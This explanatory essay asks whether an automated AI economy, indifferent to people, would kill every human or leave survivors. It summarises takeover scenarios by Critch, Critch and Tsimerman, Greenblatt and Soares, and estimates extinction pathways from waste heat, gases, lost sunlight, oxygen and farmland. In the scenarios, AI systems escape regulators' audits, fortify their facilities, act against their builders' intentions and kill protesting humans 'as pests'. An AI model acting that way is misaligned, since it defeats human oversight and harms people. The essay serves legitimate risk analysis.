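# Would an indifferent AI economy kill every human or leave survivors?

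## What would count as extinction, and what would count as survival?

Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether human extinction would require an attack. In the most familiar accounts, an AI system pursues some goal, people stand in the way, and it kills them. In other accounts, firms and states hand more and more of their work to AI systems, and the automated economy grows until it uses up or poisons something that people cannot live without. People then die roughly as the animals in a valley die when engineers flood it for a reservoir. *Side-effect extinction* is the death of all humans as a by-product of activity that does not aim at killing them.

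That definition is hard to meet because it requires all humans to die. An economy could starve billions of people through indifference and still leave some alive, and nobody running it would have a reason to look for them.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an indifferent AI economy in enough detail to debate. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term *production web* for a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need human workers or customers.

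The scenario starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software manage their staff directly, and it replaces even some chief executives. Most firms adopt it because those that don't fall behind.

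The automated firms then begin to deal mostly with each other, because they negotiate faster than firms that wait for people. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. The turning point of the story is that these industries can keep themselves going with no outside input. One of the companies builds software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

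Oversight fails while people are still living well. The web sells them abundant goods at very low prices. Human-run banks are too slow for it, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. Lawsuits also fail, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, the facilities are everywhere, heavily defended, and so necessary for meeting basic needs that nobody can switch them off. The companies no longer need to keep humans content, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't, then gradually run down "until humans can no longer survive".

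Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and a third time with banks that automate and keep up, while countries with loose rules boom and strict ones loosen theirs or lose significance. He keeps the ending the same, word for word, to illustrate what he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that reaches the same end whichever party carries out each step. Competitive pressure to produce drives the process toward that end. Fixing or closing one company may not stop it, because another can take over the role.

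In his fast version, humans lose control in little more than a year. A fictional company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. There are five DAOs on day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO buys control of real estate firms and gives away solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of month twelve. It also builds robot farms that feed a large part of humanity for free. Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the surface of the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. To avoid a conflict, the three DAOs divide the Earth and the space above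 it into conical sectors, and each fortifies its own. This version ends with the same sentence about land, water and oxygen.

Taken literally, five new factories a day from each existing one means that the number of factories grows sixfold daily if none shut down, so one factory becomes about 60 million in ten days. The *industrial doubling time*, the time an automated economy needs to double its physical output, would be a little over nine hours. Critch takes no position on how fast a real version could go. The division of the planet is probably more useful for judging whether anyone would survive. Three owners claim all the land, but claiming an ice sheet is very different from building a factory on it. The free food matters too, because people who have come to depend on robot farms are poorly prepared to feed themselves when the deliveries stop.

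### Solar panels on the farmland

Four years later, Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sorts AI catastrophes by who, if anyone, meant to kill. It includes a separate story for the case where nobody did, under the heading "unintentional omnicide".

In this scenario, language models take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common as household and office help from 2027. By 2028 or 2029 people are arguing over whether robots have moral rights, and a growing number of jurisdictions grant them. Some countries eventually let AI systems stand for office. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons, outdo humans at almost all the remaining work, and become the main producers and consumers. Humans now have little money and few votes. In region after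 region, farming earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, so food runs short. In some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. Some humans protest violently, and the robots kill them "as pests". Those killings are deliberate, but the rest of the deaths come from starvation and other side effects of the machine economy.

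The section is introduced as a scenario in which all humans die, but the paper's abstract defines omnicide more loosely, as the killing of "all or almost all humans". The story ends, a few years after the world has given up agriculture, with the death of "most remaining humans", which implies that some survive. A death toll of 99.9% would satisfy "almost all" and leave about eight million people alive, roughly the population of New York City.

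This is not a serious flaw in a paper meant to help people imagine such futures well enough to prevent them, since anyone who would act to save everybody would also act to save 99.9%. But it means that these stories don't establish whether anyone would survive. All of Critch's versions are mostly about how people lose control, and they cover the deaths in one sentence, without saying how fast people die, where, or by what mechanism. The resources listed in that sentence would also be lost in different ways, since farmland disappears field by field but everyone breathes from the same atmosphere. A reader can therefore accept that people lose control and still doubt that everyone dies.

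The doubt has some expert support. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, judges it implausible that pollution, resource depletion, soil erosion and deforestation would lead directly to full extinction. But it is discussing damage done by human industry, which would stop if its workers and customers died, whereas the automated mines and mills of a production web would keep running. The survey does take seriously the possibility that a highly capable AI system might alter the Earth's environment on a large scale and kill everyone through indifference. However, it gives this only one clause, which explains the mechanism no more than Critch's last sentence does.

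### Who has to be dead

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction biologically, as complete only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short if anybody lived through it. A surviving group that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and concluding that it will die out takes further assumptions about biology and the technology it has left. ÓhÉigeartaigh uses a slightly weaker standard, under which a catastrophe must eliminate virtually all humans, across every kind of environment they live in, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or have children. If only forty elderly people were left on an island, they would be survivors by the biological definition, but the catastrophe would already meet ÓhÉigeartaigh's standard. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates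 because their subject is killing, so if an economy let people live out their lives childless, the species could end but this would not count as omnicide.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gives a stricter and odder definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He wanted one precise enough to put a probability on. He defines an *AI takeover* as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power, where "misaligned" means that they act flagrantly against the intentions of the people who built them. Extinction then means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it.

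Under the time limit, a band of survivors that dies out after two centuries counts as an extinction if the takeover caused it, but one that lasts four centuries before dying out does not. The causal condition, together with an explicit exception, excludes a humanity that makes an informed decision to come to an end. Greenblatt also gives "dead" a special meaning. If AIs scan people's brains and run them as software (an "upload"), those people do not count as dead if they consent or would be content with it on reflection. A planet without a single living human body could therefore count as survival, though Sienicki and Sienicki would have to call it extinct. Rewiring a person's brain without consent, so that he or she becomes someone very different, does count as a death, so humanity could in principle go extinct while billions of healthy human bodies remained alive. Greenblatt thinks such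 outcomes unlikely and includes them for completeness.

Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs acquire their power through payment or trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Read strictly, this definition may well exclude the slow version of Critch's production web, in which companies give their workers generous pensions and deliver the goods they sell. The fast version, in which armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to disarm, fits the definition much better. An estimate of what happens after a takeover therefore does not necessarily apply to Critch's story, even when both end with industry covering the planet.

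### Ways of being left alive

A *remnant* is a small human population that survives after most people have died, such as a few thousand herders and fishers still living in the far north ten years after the last grain shipment. Their survival over the next century depends partly on whether they number at least the *minimum viable population*, the smallest group likely to persist for a stated period despite inbreeding and chance losses.

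Some people might survive because of where they live. A *refuge* is a place that stays habitable without special equipment because the damage has not reached it, such as an island with its own fields and fishing grounds, far from any mine or power plant. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which parts of the world best withstand global catastrophes, lists isolation and self-sufficiency in food among the most common advantages. It finds Australia resilient to the widest range of disasters, though no place resists them all. But the review covers disasters such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and pandemics, and an expanding industry would affect different places. Australia's sunshine and ore could make it one of the first places that a production web builds on.

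A *shelter* is an enclosed or protected habitat that people keep running with their own technology. One example would be a sealed complex under a mountain whose residents generate power, clean their air and grow food under lamps. They could survive without a favorable location, but they would need spare parts to maintain their equipment.

People might also survive because AIs let them. A *reservation* is a habitat that AIs deliberately leave alone or maintain for people, such as a river valley that automated companies agree not to build on. Greenblatt describes AIs boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere while keeping humans alive in an enclosure. He calls the enclosure a shelter, but if AIs run it, it is a reservation, because the people inside depend on the AIs' continued willingness to maintain it.

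Those inhabitants would be alive but would have lost nearly everything else. *Permanent disempowerment* is an outcome in which humans live on but can never again decide what happens to them or to the world. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from extinction and point out that a permanently disempowered population could be large and materially prosperous. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the condition in another of their stories, in which AIs do eventually kill on purpose. After a global war, the survivors live under the rule of AI systems that make their lives pleasant and entertaining, and many fall in love with AIs deployed to placate them. The survivors no longer have the power to investigate security matters, and they fail to notice the construction of a robot economy that can run without them. Once it is running, the AIs harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel.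 Disempowerment need not end in extinction, but humans would have no say in whether it did.

Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term, existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An *existential catastrophe* is such an outcome, which for humans means extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Bostrom used the category "crunches" for futures where human life continues in some form but can never develop much further. Examples would include a remnant living in places a machine economy leaves unused, or people living comfortably on a reservation they can never leave.

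The wording is ambiguous because a production web is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, even defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, without limiting the word to our species, so machines that outlived us might seem to qualify. He clearly does not mean this, since the 2002 paper counts it as extinction if a badly programmed superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device, and the 2013 paper specifies that the lost potential is for *desirable* development. Still, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found the notion unclear enough to need a survey of rival definitions.

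Bostrom's 2013 paper also quotes the best-known argument that the last one per cent matters enormously. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years more. The argument depends on survivors being able to rebuild. After a nuclear war they would inherit an empty planet, whereas the survivors of a production web would share theirs with whatever had displaced them. A remnant may therefore matter far less for the long future here than in Parfit's example, though survival would matter just as much to the people in it.

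### How would it get everyone?

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, put this question to every supposed cause of extinction. People live scattered over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time and some with several years of food in store, so a catastrophe has to kill everybody or keep the survivors from ever recovering. For an indifferent AI economy the question comes apart into three:

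- Does the damage reach everywhere? If it stops short, there are refuges.
- Can people protect themselves where it does reach? If so, there are shelters.
- Will anyone powerful spare them? If so, there are reservations.

Humans die out only if the damage reaches everywhere, the shelters fail and nobody with power steps in. These three conditions could share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of being met. If the chances are independent, all three are met one time in eight. If a single fact settles all of them, such as how large the economy grows before it stops, they are met together half the time. For example, an economy big enough to overheat the whole planet with its *waste heat*, the heat that all energy use finally releases into its surroundings, would endanger people on islands and in bunkers, and protecting them would take a lot of resources.

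Greenblatt regards the first two questions as mostly settled. He thinks AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion, so survival depends on whether they have some motive to spare people. But his examples of expansion are boiling the oceans and dismantling the Earth, which nobody could survive by living on an island. Covering wheat fields with solar panels is expansion on a much smaller scale. An automated economy might stop growing once it has taken the good farmland, or it might keep growing until the oceans boil. The case for some humans surviving is much stronger if growth stops at the farmland.

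## Which planetary changes would be lethal everywhere at once?

Heat, long-lived gases and the loss of sunlight would reach every island. They differ greatly in how much industry it would take to cause them and in whether anyone could survive them outdoors.

### Waste heat

The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. When industry adds heat to what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat too. So far the extra heat is tiny. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) divided the world's energy use in 2022, an average of about 20 trillion watts, by the Earth's surface area and got 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap almost seventy times as much.

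A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is the temperature in kelvin. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre at an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, Balbi and Lingam's balance of incoming and outgoing heat comes down to

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^¼

The table puts multiples of today's energy use into this formula. The years are plain compound growth from today's level.

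| Energy use compared with today | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming by the formula | Years at 3% annual growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1 °C | 156 | 7 |
| 500 times | 20 | 6 °C | 210 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 °C | 234 | 10 |
| 4,300 times | 172 | 42 °C | 283 | 12 |
| 10,800 times | 432 | 85 °C | 314 | 13 |

A hundredfold rise adds about as much heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, a little under 4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists expect that doubling to warm the Earth by about 3 °C rather than 1 °C, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The formula leaves out this effect, and Balbi and Lingam say it probably underestimates the warming. The true dates would come sooner, though only by one or two doubling times.

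One set of ecological models suggests that a rapid warming of 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth become too hot for placental mammals, including people. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is too hot and humid. Once the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, passes about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats and dies within hours.

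Even after 12 °C of warming, some regions would be cool enough for people to survive outdoors. Midsummer at the South Pole averages about −27 °C, so the pole would stay well below freezing. Northern Siberia, Greenland and Patagonia would still have bearable summers, and people who had moved there in time and had food could live outdoors.

They would lose that option at the runaway greenhouse threshold. An atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space, however hot the ground gets. Sunlight already supplies 238, leaving room for roughly 40 to 60 more, and a thousandfold rise in energy use would add 40. Some climate models reach the threshold when sunlight strengthens by a tenth, which adds about as much heat as 600 times today's energy use. Past the threshold, the temperature keeps rising until the oceans have turned to steam, and nowhere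 on the surface stays habitable.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives a much-repeated date for when the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C. Dividing a constant of about 10 by the growth rate gives the number of years, which is 67 at 15% a year. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that people would be dead long before then. The starting point is also wrong for a forecast, because the paper takes 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and applies it to all the energy that humanity uses. If only the data centres grew that fast, they would need about forty years to reach today's total energy use, and the 67 years would start from there.

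### How fast could industry grow a thousandfold?

How soon waste heat makes a planet uninhabitable depends far more on how fast energy use grows than on the exact threshold. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows 1% a year, a planet stays habitable for at most about a thousand years after exponential growth begins. An automated economy might grow fast enough to reach the threshold in a decade or two.

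The most thorough estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the cost of robots and computer chips to replace the workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made. He finds that industry could double in about a year. With construction delays, doubling takes longer but still well under two years, and an economy that gives up fossil fuels would take closer to two years.

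The result looks less strange once one sees why economies grow slowly now. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that can build robots remove that limit. Binder assumes no new technology at all, which makes his estimate cautious. On the other hand, he assumes that the methods of 2017 keep working at many times the scale, and he leaves out the rising cost of poorer ores. (He thinks this matters little, since mining makes up only about 1% of output.)

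The start would also be slow. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If the remaining eight doublings took a year each, energy use would reach a thousand times today's level after about fourteen years. At two years each, it would take twenty-two.

In a technical companion, *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder examines whether growth could be faster by estimating how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another one. Using panels made from thin plastic film that last a single year, he finds that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. This is an upper limit based on one industry, and he thinks vehicles, robots and chips may well keep growth slower than this. Today's factories give little guidance. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the doubling time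 of robot production at about three years on average and six months for humanoids, but the humanoid industry made only about 16,000 machines in 2025.

If industry grew this fast, the climate would lag behind it. An extra 40 watts per square metre would warm the upper 70 metres of the ocean by about 6 °C in the first year, and the economy might have doubled again by then. People in the tropics would have perhaps a year or two to leave.

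### Why the source of the energy matters

All of this assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface. Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and power beamed from space adds energy from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Most of the light that falls on a solar panel on the ground would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds only the part that would have been reflected into space.

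Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which absorbs all light and turns all of it into useful power, adds at most 30% as much heat as fusion for the same power. Real panels do worse. A panel with 25% efficiency that reflects 5% of the light, placed on sand that reflected 30%, adds about one watt of heat for each watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add two and a half. The panel's advantage in a desert is therefore smaller than it first looks, but over dark forest or open sea a panel adds very little heat.

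The more important difference is that ground-based solar power is limited by land area. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would yield about 6 quadrillion watts, 300 times today's energy use. If the panels made the land absorb an extra tenth of the light falling on it, they would add about 6 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, equivalent to one and a half doublings of carbon dioxide, or 4 to 5 °C of warming. That would be a disaster, but the heat alone would not kill everybody, and people would instead starve because the panels left them nowhere to grow food.

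The build-out might run short of copper before it covers all the land. By Binder's figures, full coverage would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Known resources are 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for less than a third of the land, although an economy of this kind could presumably learn to use more aluminium.

So an economy that runs on ground-based solar power alone cannot reach the runaway threshold. Binder expects rapid growth to rely on solar power, because fission plants take too long to build and fusion is still speculative. But he is asking what grows fastest, and an economy that had already covered the land with solar panels would need another energy source to keep growing. It could use fusion without running short of fuel, since by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures the deuterium in seawater would last 25 million years at a thousand times today's energy use. It could also collect solar power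 in space, and if the machines used that power there, the waste heat would not reach the Earth. Whether waste heat kills everyone therefore depends heavily on which energy source the economy turns to and where it uses the power.

### Boiling the oceans

Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives boiling oceans as an example but doesn't estimate the energy required. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating all of it to 100 °C and then turning it to steam would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, most of it for the change from water to steam. The Earth absorbs about that much energy from sunlight in 940 years.

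Boiling the oceans quickly would destroy the machines too. If the economy's energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would release enough heat to boil them after 22 years, assuming none escaped to space. By then it would be giving off about 155,000 watts per square metre. To radiate that much heat, the surface would have to be at about 1,000 °C, well above the melting point of aluminium. A runaway greenhouse effect would boil the oceans more slowly. At 2,000 times today's energy use, about 30 watts per square metre would fail to escape to space, and the oceans would take some 8,000 years to boil away.

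Boiling oceans would also be a poor coolant. Each fourteen metres of ocean that turned to steam would add about one atmosphere of pressure, and water under two atmospheres boils at 120 °C instead of 100 °C. Anything that relied on the sea for cooling would soon face higher pressure and hotter water.

Literally boiling the oceans would therefore add almost nothing to the danger. If the heating is slow, everyone outdoors dies in the early years, while the oceans are still liquid. "Boiling the oceans" is most useful as shorthand for waste heat beyond the runaway greenhouse threshold.

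### Losing the Sun

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people could kill everyone in at least two ways while gathering energy. It could burn the biosphere, meaning all living things, as fuel. Or it could surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and leave the Earth to freeze.

Soares says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This is roughly right. Living things contain around 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about eight times the energy of a day's sunlight per square metre of land. But the biosphere can only be burned once, and it holds about 33 years' supply of energy at today's rate of use. An economy a thousand times larger would use it up in twelve days. The energy is therefore a weak motive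 for harvesting every forest, though Soares argues that a weak motive is enough for an indifferent AI.

If sunlight vanished, the Earth would keep losing heat at about 238 watts per square metre, enough to cool the air by about 2 °C a day. Places far from the sea would freeze within a week or two. The top layer of the ocean stores nearly thirty times as much heat as the air and would take most of a year to reach freezing point. Deep water would stay liquid under the ice for much longer.

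However, surrounding the Sun with collectors might not have this effect. Unless the collectors stored the energy they absorbed or beamed it elsewhere, they would give it off as infrared radiation. If they orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does, the Earth would still receive roughly as much energy as before, but as invisible heat. A black sphere at our distance, warmed by the Sun's full output, would average about 5 °C. The Earth's surface might stay around freezing instead of falling far below it. Plants can't grow by infrared light, so farming would still end within months, and people outdoors would starve.

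A Dyson sphere would come late. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Sun's output is about 20 trillion times humanity's energy use. Energy use would have to double 44 times to reach that level, whereas waste heat becomes lethal everywhere after about ten doublings. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the climate damage from rapid industrialisation both more important than the Dyson sphere and easier to believe.

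Collectors near the Earth could become dangerous much sooner. Climate models suggest that if the Earth lost around a tenth of its sunlight, ice could eventually cover the planet. Collectors large enough to block that much would yield only about 200 times today's energy use at 25% efficiency. But they would shade the Earth only if they were between it and the Sun, and equally good sunlight is available to either side. An economy might build in between through carelessness, but the engineering doesn't require it.

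### Gases that spread everywhere

Carbon dioxide mixes through one hemisphere in a month or two and through both in about a year, so no country can avoid it. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil and gas add up to about a thousand years' supply at today's rate of energy use. An economy that ran only on these fuels and doubled every year would burn them all in nine or ten years. Binder expects the effect on the climate to limit this, but it would do so only if whoever runs the economy cares about that effect.

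Binder's tables list at least 7,500 billion tonnes of fossil carbon. If an economy burned 10,000 billion tonnes within a few decades, carbon dioxide would rise to about half a percent of the air. Many countries set their limit for an eight-hour working day around that level, so people could still breathe the air. The warming would be more dangerous. Carbon dioxide would have doubled four times from its pre-industrial level, and at about 3 °C per doubling, the planet would warm by about 12 °C, enough to make large regions unlivable. Cold regions would remain livable, so burning fossil fuels could kill most people but probably not everyone.

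Some rarer gases are much more powerful. Sulphur hexafluoride, which engineers use to insulate high-voltage switches, stays in the air for around a thousand years or more. Each part per billion traps about 0.57 watts per square metre. At that rate, roughly 1.8 billion tonnes of it would trap 40 watts per square metre, as much heat as a thousandfold rise in energy use would release. That is about the weight of steel the world makes each year. Present emissions are below 10,000 tonnes a year, and if they grew in step with the economy, they would add up to that amount after about seventeen doublings. The gas matters most for a solar-powered economy, which would produce too little waste heat to kill everyone. Emissions at 300 times today's rate would take about six centuries to reach the same total. An economy that found some large new use for the gas, and had no reason to seal its equipment,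 might take far less time.

Poisonous gases are less suited to killing everybody. Chlorine, sulphur dioxide and hydrogen fluoride react quickly or wash out in rain, so their concentrations fall steeply with distance from the source. A gas has to be fairly unreactive to last long enough to spread over the world, and unreactive gases are generally safer to breathe. Carbon monoxide is a partial exception, since it lasts about two months. Keeping the whole atmosphere at 100 parts per million, a level that makes people ill, would take about 3,000 billion tonnes a year, while humanity now emits a little under 40 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year. Pollution could make whole continents unlivable, but islands upwind would probably escape.

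### Does the oxygen run out?

Critch's example of atmospheric oxygen, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is vivid but probably mistaken.

The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon would use 27,000 billion tonnes of it, or about 2%. Coal, oil and gas also contain hydrogen, which takes up a little more. For a person at sea level, the loss would be about the same as climbing a 200-metre hill. In La Rinconada, a mining town in Peru at 5,100 metres, people live with little more than half the oxygen available at sea level. Industry would have to remove something like half of the atmosphere's oxygen before it accidentally suffocated everyone.

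Smelting would not use up the atmosphere's oxygen either. Most metals come from ores that already contain oxygen, which smelting removes. Smelting with carbon releases that oxygen as carbon dioxide, while some newer methods use electricity and can release it as pure oxygen. Ores that contain sulphur do take oxygen from the air when they burn, but very little. Processing all the copper resources in Binder's tables would use about 3 billion tonnes of oxygen, a few millionths of what the atmosphere holds.

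Killing all plants would not quickly deplete the oxygen in the air. If every living thing died and rotted, along with the carbon in the soil, the decay would use less than 1% of the oxygen. The rest would react slowly with rocks and last for perhaps millions of years.

Rock is the only plausible oxygen sink that is large enough. Volcanic basalt contains iron that can still take up oxygen, and machines could speed up the reaction by grinding the basalt to powder. To bind half of the atmosphere's oxygen, they would have to crush a layer roughly 120 metres thick over all the land on Earth. Mining on that scale would endanger people more immediately than the loss of oxygen. An AI could also remove oxygen on purpose, for example to stop its machines from rusting. That might still count as a side effect, since the aim would not be to kill, but it differs greatly from the gradual depletion Critch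 describes.

His argument doesn't depend on that example. He also lists farmland and drinking water, which industry can use up without any exotic engineering.

### Would the machines need a cool planet too?

Computers also fail when they overheat, so an AI economy might protect the climate to keep itself running. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) identifies the planet's ability to shed heat as a limit on AI growth, and notes that switching to carbon-free power would only delay the problem.

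Machines tolerate far more heat than people do. Ordinary chips run at 80 to 100 °C and can shed heat into any surroundings cooler than that, while a human body fails in humid air at 35 °C. Between those temperatures, machines would lose only a modest amount of efficiency, which an engineer would design around. The theoretical minimum energy for changing one bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so it would rise by 15% if the Earth warmed by 42 °C. Silicon solar panels would lose perhaps a sixth of their output.

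The runaway threshold might be a better reason to stop. Beyond it, extra heat no longer brings the planet to a new balance, and an atmosphere of hot steam would threaten the machines as well. An economy that planned ahead would therefore have reason to keep its heat below that level and put further growth into space. This would also protect the last people living near the poles from the heat, because their homes would stay bearable until about the same point, but it would not prevent factories from being built where they live.

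That protection depends on the economy acting as a whole. A single firm that adds a power station gets all the profit and suffers only a tiny share of the warming, as human firms do when they emit carbon dioxide. There is also little time to react, because an economy that doubles every year goes from half the threshold to the threshold in twelve months, while the oceans are still warming from heat already released.

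The table ranks the pathways by how likely each seems to kill everyone outdoors as a by-product. The times assume that the economy starts at today's size, and they ignore the lag in the climate's response.

| Pathway | Industry needed | Time at 3% annual growth | Time at yearly doubling | Who could survive outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat from fusion, fission or power beamed from space | About 1,000 times today's energy use | 234 years | 10 years | People near the poles until the runaway threshold, then nobody |
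| Long-lived fluorinated gases | About 1.8 billion tonnes released | 290 years | 17 years | As for waste heat |
| Collectors that shade the Earth | About 200 times today's energy use, in one particular place | 180 years | 8 years | Few or none once ice covers the planet |
| Collectors around the Sun | About 20 trillion times today's energy use | 1,030 years | 44 years | Nobody for long, since crops fail |
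| Burning all fossil carbon | About 1,000 years' supply at today's rate | 116 years | 9 to 10 years | People in cold regions |
| Poisonous gases | Dozens of times the weight of today's carbon dioxide emissions, every year | Depends on the industry | Depends on the industry | People far from the sources |
| Boiling the oceans | 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules | Over 400 years | Over 22 years | Nobody, but they would have died earlier of heat |
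| Using up the oxygen | Crushing 120 metres of rock over all land | No realistic date | No realistic date | Everyone, until the digging reached them |

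## What would losing farmland, water and clean air region by region do?

An automated economy running on solar power would probably take the world's farmland long before it overheated the planet. Heat and long-lived gases affect everyone, but a solar farm built on a wheat field starves only the people who depended on that wheat. This kind of damage spreads one field, river or city at a time, so it could kill billions of people and still leave survivors.

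### How much land would the panels take?

Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would yield 300 times present energy use, which works out to about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Cropland covers nearly 16 million square kilometres, a little over a tenth of the land, so panels on all of it would yield about 30 times present use.

Both figures are upper limits for this kind of panel because they are for land covered completely. Solar farms today have space between the rows and average closer to 10 watts per square metre. At that density, the world's cropland would supply only about eight times present energy use, and a growing economy would cover that land with panels sooner.

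At the higher density, an economy of today's size would need 3% of the cropland, an area about as big as Spain. After five doublings it would need all the cropland, and after a little over three more it would need the rest of the land. If the economy doubled every year, people who moved to the hills after losing their fields would have about three years before solar panels covered the hills too.

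Solar panels might not cover farmland first. The Sahara alone could supply about 18 times present energy use, and people grow little food there. But farmland is flat, already cleared, and close to roads and power lines, which may be why panels replace crops in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. If energy use doubled every year, filling the Sahara first would delay the loss of farmland by about four years.

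Copper would limit the last stage more than the first. By Binder's figures, covering the cropland would take about 560 million tonnes of copper, a little over a third of known resources. So an economy could take every farm but run into serious shortages before it had taken every valley.

A surviving group would need very little land. The world now has about 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, and more than a third of the calories grown on it go to animals. Ten thousand people farming intensively with fertiliser, good seed and some machinery could therefore live on 10 to 20 square kilometres, about a ten-millionth of the Earth's land. Without those inputs, they might need 100 square kilometres, still less than a millionth.

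Suppose panels and factories covered 99.9% of the land. If the remaining thousandth were as fertile as the average, it could feed a thousandth of humanity, or eight million people. It would probably be much less fertile, since builders would leave steep, dark and icy places until last. But even if it fed only a hundredth as many people, 80,000 would survive. Some of them might not need fields, because people can live largely by fishing and hunting on northern coasts, where builders would have less reason to put panels because they produce almost nothing in winter.

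Mining is one measure of how far industry is from such coverage. *Post-2020 conservation priorities are threatened by global mining* estimates that the world's mines cover at least 145,000 square kilometres, about 0.1% of the land. If mines grew three-hundredfold along with the energy supply, they would cover 29%.

Mines also do damage well beyond their boundaries. *Mining triggers extensive additional deforestation in sub-Saharan Africa* found extra forest loss up to 20 kilometres away, totalling about 34 times what the mines themselves cleared. However, much of that loss came from farms, towns and roads that grew up around the mines. Automated mines would still need roads, but they wouldn't attract farmers because there would be no miners to feed.

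### Who could still buy food?

Food prices could kill people even in regions without solar panels. A hectare of panels yielding 40 watts per square metre produces about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would bring in $35,000 if machines paid only one cent per kilowatt-hour. The same hectare under wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, worth about $875 at $250 a tonne.

A landowner choosing by income alone would keep growing wheat only if it sold for about $10 a kilogram. A person living on bread needs about 250 kilograms of wheat a year, which would then cost $2,500 instead of about $60. Even if half the income from the electricity went to paying for the solar panels, the wheat would cost $1,250. Someone who had lost his job to a machine might be unable to afford that, and could starve even where the shops had plenty of food.

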